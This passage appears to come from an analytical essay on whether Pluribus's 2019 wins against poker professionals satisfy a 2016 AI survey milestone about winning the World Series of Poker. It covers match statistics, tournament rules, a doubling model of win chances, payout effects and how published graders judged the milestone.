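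The two-sided interval seems the fairer summary because a clear loss would also have been an important finding, though a one-sided test is defensible when the question is whether a program makes money. The players played 13 hands more than the agreed 10,000, and Brown and Sandholm left out the extra hands. Including them would have raised the margin to 50.9 and, if the standard error stayed the same, lowered the two-sided p-value to 0.042. A result that falls below 0.05 only because of 13 hands shouldn't carry much weight by itself. The one-sided p-value would be 0.021, the figure that Facebook AI gives, so its announcement probably counted the extra hands.

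### One professional against five copies

In the second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. The professionals were Chris Ferguson, who won the Main Event in 2000 and has won six World Series events in all, and Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles. Each played 5,000 hands at home, on their own schedule. Facebook paid each of them $2,000 and offered another $2,000 to whoever did better, which Ferguson won. Both men had won millions, and this was less than a dollar per hand, so professional pride was probably the stronger incentive.

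The copies didn't adapt to their opponents and had no information about who those opponents were, so they couldn't coordinate against the human. To further reduce the effect of luck, Brown and Sandholm replayed each hand with another copy in the human's seat and compared the two results.

Facebook AI later added a third player, Loeliger, who had also been in the pool for the first experiment. The margins below are in mbb per hand after AIVAT. The two-sided intervals and Loeliger's p-value are calculated from the standard errors.

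| Experiment | Hands | Pluribus's margin | Standard error | One-sided p-value | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one copy | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 | −1 to 97 |
| Ferguson and Elias, five copies each | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 | 3 to 62 |
| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 | −14 to 65 |
| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 | −3 to 83 |
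| Loeliger alone | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.31 | −15 to 25 |

The combined result for Ferguson and Elias is also statistically significant in a two-sided test. Including Loeliger reduces the average margin to 23 mbb per hand and the standard error to about 10.5, so the evidence that Pluribus beats the three players as a group is about as strong as the evidence that it beats Ferguson and Elias.

Facebook AI writes that many people consider Loeliger the best in the world at six-player no-limit cash games, and he nearly broke even against Pluribus. His result is consistent with a small win for either side. It suggests that Pluribus was at least close to the best human at this game, but doesn't show that it was better.

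The two experiments are more convincing together than separately. If Pluribus were only as good as its opponents, luck would produce two results this strong about once in 500 tries. The evidence for Libratus is still stronger, since its match had a p-value of 0.0002.

### Could the professionals have found a weakness?

As in the Libratus match, stacks were reset to the same size before every hand, so these experiments didn't test short or unequal stacks either. Resetting helps the statistics, and Brown and Sandholm also point out that the starting stack of 100 big blinds is the standard amount to bring to a table. This is a good justification for cash games, where players can top up their chips.

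The other objection is that people might have learned to beat Pluribus with more practice. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players at first, then lost as humans gained experience. Facebook AI replies that thousands of hands over several days gave the professionals "ample time to search for weaknesses and adapt."

The professionals seem to have had less chance to find weaknesses in Pluribus than in Libratus. Each of Libratus's opponents played about 30,000 hands directly against it and could study them with three partners. In the first Pluribus experiment, the busiest player played 9,121 hands and the least busy 488, and Pluribus had only a minor part in most of them. The organisers also asked the players not to discuss the experiment while it was running. But Pluribus used the same strategy throughout, while Libratus repaired its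 strategy every night, so the professionals could have kept exploiting any weakness they found in Pluribus. Pluribus's results also held fairly steady over the 12 days.

The professionals didn't describe any weakness in Pluribus. Ferguson said it was "really hard to pin him down on any kind of hand" and praised how much it won with its good hands. Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random, which people try to do but mostly can't do consistently. In WJCT's *Bet On The Bot*, he also recalls it going from mediocre to world-class "in a matter of days and weeks". Gagliano saw it make several plays that humans don't make at all, particularly in its bet sizes.

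Pluribus made "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. A donk bet opens the betting in a round after the same player ended the previous round with a call, and professionals usually consider it a mistake. Its play was consistent with their view that merely calling the big blind is a poor way to enter a hand, except from the small blind. Pluribus tried such calls early in self-play but gradually stopped making them.

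Most of these comments come from announcements by the two institutions that built Pluribus, which had little reason to publish complaints. The comments are still useful because these players can recognize a beatable opponent and could have blamed their losses on bad luck. A longer series of matches would have been a better test, but Brown had no plans for one. "We're going to close the books on poker now," he says in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, where he calls six-player hold'em "the final milestone".

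## Whether beating professionals in matches meets the survey's wording

Pluribus won a cash game in which every hand started with equal stacks, but the World Series of Poker, which the survey named, is a series of tournaments. Whether the 2019 result counts depends on what "well enough to win the World Series of Poker" requires. It could mean that a program plays as well as top professionals, that it would have a good chance in the Main Event, or that it actually wins.

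The wording mostly supports reading the item as a test of skill. "Well enough to win" describes how well the program plays, and under the survey's definition of "feasible," respondents were supposed to ignore whether a lab would choose to build it. But the item names the World Series of Poker, so it's fair to ask whether skill shown in matches would carry over to a tournament.

Read very literally, the phrase requires less than professional skill. Jonathan Tamayo's last opponent for the 2024 title was an amateur, Jordan Griff, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *WSOP makes rule changes following last year’s Main Event controversy*. If Griff had won, he would have met the literal wording. Few respondents can have had such a low standard in mind, since meeting it would show almost nothing about AI.

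### Could a program enter?

The 2016 series opened on 31 May, while the survey was still collecting answers. WSOP's *2016 World Series of Poker Official Tournament Rules* (2016) limit entry to "persons 21 years of age and older", who must show photo identification and certify their eligibility in person. The rules also ban "assisted play", so a player couldn't follow a program's instructions.

During the 2024 final table, Tamayo consulted friends between hands, and photos appeared to show one of them running poker software on a laptop. The organisers said this broke no rule, but tightened the rules for 2025. Rule 64.d, quoted in Card Player's *What's The Rule On Electronic Devices At The Poker Table?*, now bans players and spectators from using charts, apps, artificial intelligence or any other electronic aid that could give a player an advantage.

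A lab can't enter a program just by paying the $10,000 fee, but the organisers could make an exception. The 2016 rules let them award entries by any means they consider appropriate, and Card Player's *Why Does The World Series Of Poker Have Such Detailed Rules?* quotes a current rule that gives them "sole and absolute discretion" over the tournament's best interests.

If the item required an actual win, it would have been partly a forecast about casino policy. The survey's definition sets aside the lab's choices but doesn't mention the casino's, and it makes sense to set aside both.

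### Why one win is a poor test

Suppose 8,192 players start with equal stacks. The winner finishes with 8,192 times the starting stack, which is 13 doublings (2¹³ = 8,192). If a player wins each doubling with probability p and is eliminated otherwise, the chance of winning the tournament is p¹³.

| Chance of winning each doubling | Chance of winning the tournament | Compared with an average entrant |
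|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 in 8,192 | 1 time |
| 0.55 | about 1 in 2,370 | 3.5 times |
| 0.60 | about 1 in 770 | 11 times |

Even a player who wins 60% of doublings would need to enter about 530 annual Main Events to have an even chance of winning one. To have an even chance in a single event, a player would have to win about 95% of doublings. So no person or program has a "good chance" of winning the Main Event in the ordinary sense. At most, one can reasonably require a program to have as good a chance as a top professional.

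Unlike in the model, real players win and lose most of their chips in smaller amounts, and they can lose half a stack and recover. Their advantage also changes with their opponents and stack size. The model's field size is realistic. PokerNews' *WSOP Main Event Payouts Announced* (2026) gives 9,208 entries for the 2026 Main Event, or 13.2 doublings.

The Pluribus results give a rough idea of which row of the table is realistic. Treat a player's stack as a random walk that ends when it reaches zero or doubles. If the player wins m big blinds per hand on average, the variance per hand is v and the stack is S big blinds, then

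p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2mS/v)).

Pluribus's margin against the five professionals was 0.0477 big blinds per hand. Before any correction for luck, the standard error over 10,000 hands was 0.088 big blinds, so the variance per hand, v, is about 77. With a stack of 100 big blinds, the chance of doubling it, p, is 0.53, and 13 doublings in a row would happen about once in 3,800 attempts. Raising p to 0.60 would take a margin of roughly 0.15 big blinds per hand, about three times Pluribus's margin against the professionals. That may be possible against weaker players, but shorter stacks reduce p because luck has more influence.

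Data on human players point to a similar range. In *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker* (2011), Steven Levitt and Thomas Miles looked at players whom others had rated highly skilled before the 2010 World Series. These players earned an average return of over 30% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost about 15%, so the skilled players collected about 1.5 times as much prize money per dollar of entry fees. If their chances of winning a Main Event were higher in the same proportion, they would win about 52% of their doublings. The figures cover many events and a large group of players, so the very best probably do better.

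Skill matters at the World Series, but its effect shows over many entries. The best program in the world could go centuries without winning, and a mediocre one could win on its first try. The matches against Libratus and Pluribus are therefore much better evidence of skill than one championship would be.

### What a tournament adds

The most obvious difference from a cash game is the prize money. The 2026 winner finished with all 552 million chips but received $10 million of the $85.6 million prize pool. The rest went to players who had lost every chip, down to $15,000 for 1,382nd place. Each chip a player wins is therefore worth less money than each chip they already have.

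Suppose three players remain with equal stacks, playing for the top three prizes from 2026: $10 million, $6 million and $3.75 million. By symmetry, each player's position is worth a third of the total, or $6.58 million. One player goes all-in, and a second must decide whether to call. Assume that a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips, which is a common approximation.

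If the second player calls and wins, they hold two-thirds of the chips against one remaining opponent. Their position is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 6 = $8.67 million. If they lose, they get $3.75 million. They stand to gain $2.08 million or lose $2.83 million, so they need to win at least

2.83 / (2.08 + 2.83) = 58% of the time.

In a cash game, ignoring the blinds, 50% would be enough. The other $0.75 million goes to the third player, who gains just because someone else was eliminated. Players respond to this incentive. Card Player reports that the 2026 rules added a penalty for using up the clock on purpose "to ladder up in the payout" by waiting for others to go broke first.

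Pluribus plays to win chips, so it would call with a 52% chance in this example and give up about $280,000 in expected prize money. But the survey question was about winning, not prize money. If only first place counts and the players are equally good, twice the chips means twice the chance of winning, so a 52% call is correct. Playing to win chips is therefore close to the right strategy for winning the title, but not quite right for a program that is better than its opponents. In the doubling model, a player who usually wins 55% of the time should refuse to risk everything at 52%, because better opportunities are likely to come.

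Researchers had worked on tournament payouts well before the survey. In *Computing Equilibria in Multiplayer Stochastic Games of Imperfect Information* (2009), Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm checked strategies they had computed for a three-player hold'em tournament with short stacks, in which players could only go all-in or fold. They found that no player could gain more than 0.5% of the entry fee by switching strategies within that simplified game. This covers only a small part of a tournament, but payouts matter a great deal there, and neither Libratus nor Pluribus was tested on it.

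Changing stack sizes are a bigger practical problem. Pluribus started every hand with 100 big blinds. By the tenth level of the 2026 Main Event, the average stack was about 75 big blinds, and a player who still had the starting 60,000 chips had only 30. Computing Pluribus's blueprint strategy cost about $144, so a hundred versions for different stack sizes would cost less than $15,000. But players at a tournament table have different stacks, and there are too many combinations to compute a strategy for each in advance. A program would have to round the stack sizes, much as Claudico rounded bets, or rely more on search during play. Either would take substantial engineering work, but probably no major new idea.

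Main Event tables also usually seat nine players rather than six. This makes the first betting round more complicated, but most players fold before the shared cards appear, so the later rounds would resemble those Pluribus played. As the field shrinks, every winner eventually has to play at a table of six, then three, then two.

Pluribus's play against weak opponents is harder to assess, because the 2019 experiments included only professionals. Pluribus didn't adapt to its opponents, whereas a good professional would change strategy to take more chips from someone who played nearly every hand. Silver Bulletin's *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* describes human players making this mistake at the World Series, using sophisticated computer-derived strategies against weak opponents when straightforward play would have earned more.

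Pluribus would probably beat amateurs by a larger margin than it beat professionals, because amateurs' mistakes should lose chips to it even if it doesn't look for them. Professionals might beat the same amateurs by an even larger margin. A program could therefore beat professionals in matches and still win slightly fewer tournaments than they do, which is the best reason to doubt that the matches settle whether AI plays well enough to win the Main Event.

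Live play seems less important. A program that receives only the cards and bets would miss what people at a table can learn from an opponent's face and hand movements, but it also wouldn't give any such information away. The poker item, unlike the StarCraft one, didn't require the program to work from video, so a lab shouldn't need to build a robot that can see and handle chips.

The last gap is that the World Series includes other kinds of poker. It had 100 live events in 2025, and the 2026 schedule published with *Lucas Jumalon Has World Title Within His Grasp* (Salituro, 2026) includes pot-limit Omaha, in which players get four private cards, and H.O.R.S.E., which rotates through five games. Pluribus would need new training to play these. But no human has to win every event, and the organisers treat the Main Event as the championship. The press release in Casino City Times' *22-year-old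 Lucas Jumalon wins the 2026 WSOP Main Event* (2026) calls the Main Event winner "World Champion of Poker".

The task would be easier if winning any single World Series of Poker event counted. The 2026 schedule includes a $10,000 championship in six-handed no-limit hold'em, which is the tournament form of the game Pluribus played.

### Poker programs since 2019

By 2025, Silver Bulletin considered computers already better than humans at poker "to a strong first approximation". Players study with solvers, programs that compute a near-equilibrium strategy for a given situation. A solver needs accurate inputs, including how opponents are likely to play, so it doesn't remove the problem of weak opponents. The 2025 rule change banned these tools because the organisers thought they could give an advantage to people competing for millions of dollars. The ban is indirect evidence that software was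 useful in real tournaments, not only in laboratory matches.

General-purpose language models were much worse. Silver Bulletin asked OpenAI's o3 model to simulate one hand with eight players. A player with an ace and a two called $625 more after three opponents had shown strength, a terrible play. o3 then split the pot between two players who had queens and fours, although a third had a better hand, queens and nines. A second test, using OpenAI's Deep Research tool for eight hands, went better but still had wrong stack sizes and an imaginary flush draw.

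This was a small, informal test of o3, a model from early 2025, and AI has changed a lot since then. The prompt was also to invent characters and narrate a story rather than play to win. Silver Bulletin expected it to be fairly easy to train language models to consult a solver when they get a poker question. In any case, the survey question covered AI in general, so a program built only for poker counts.

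### What the graders decided

Three published assessments count the milestone as met. Zhang and colleagues date it to July 2019. They weren't lenient, since they counted only one other task from the 2016 survey, playing Atari games, as achieved by the start of 2022.

Levermore (2023), in an analysis for AI Impacts, marks poker as true and calls these judgements "a little subjective". Levermore counted a task only if a lab had publicly achieved it within a year of the forecast date, which is stricter than the survey's own definition.

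Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that all three judges who graded the milestones agreed that Pluribus had met the poker one, and dates this to 2019. Neither Levermore nor Alexander counted the milestones for two other games, StarCraft and Angry Birds, as met.

Their agreement carries less weight because they all relied on the same experiments. None discusses payouts, changing stack sizes or weak opponents. They seem to have taken the item as a test of whether a program can match top professionals, which is the most natural reading.

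Katja Grace, who led the survey, was less certain in 2020. She noted that the World Series includes several kinds of poker and didn't know whether a program that had mastered hold'em could easily learn the others. Difficulty learning them would matter a lot if a program had to win across the whole festival, but little if the item means the Main Event. Doubts about full tables, live play and a failure to exploit weak players deserve more weight because they concern the Main Event itself. A program would probably need more work before it could enter, but the survey's definition allows up to a year for that.

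### When the milestone became feasible

Allowing a year of work also affects the dates. If a lab demonstrated a program in July 2019 after less than a year of work, the task was already feasible when the work began. Brown and Sandholm published the two-player version of their search method in 2018 and had Pluribus about a year later. A well-funded lab could probably have done the same, so matching professionals at six-player hold'em became feasible between mid-2018 and July 2019.

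The evidence is less direct for the Main Event. A lab starting in July 2019 would have had Pluribus's published methods and a year to extend them to changing stack sizes and more players per table. It probably could have built a program with about as good a chance of winning as a top professional, though no public test has confirmed this.

| What the item might require | First demonstration | When it became feasible |
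|---|---|---|
| Matching top professionals at six-player hold'em | July 2019 | Mid-2018 to July 2019 |
| A top professional's chance of winning the Main Event | None | Probably by July 2019 |
| Actually winning the Main Event | None | No clear date, since it depends on the organisers and on luck |

Libratus complicates the earliest of these dates because it beat four specialists in January 2017, about eight months after the survey. Under the survey's definition, beating professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em was therefore already feasible when respondents answered, even though no program had done it yet.

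Heads-up skill isn't enough for the Main Event, because a player has to get through about two weeks of play at multiplayer tables before facing a single opponent. But the 2016 World Series also had a $10,000 heads-up no-limit hold'em championship with a bracket of 128 players. The winner needs seven straight victories, so someone who wins 60% of their matches would take the title about once in 36 attempts. Libratus would have needed extra blueprint strategies for shorter stacks, which mostly required more computing time. If winning any World Series event counts, the respondents who answered "zero years" in 2016 were probably right.
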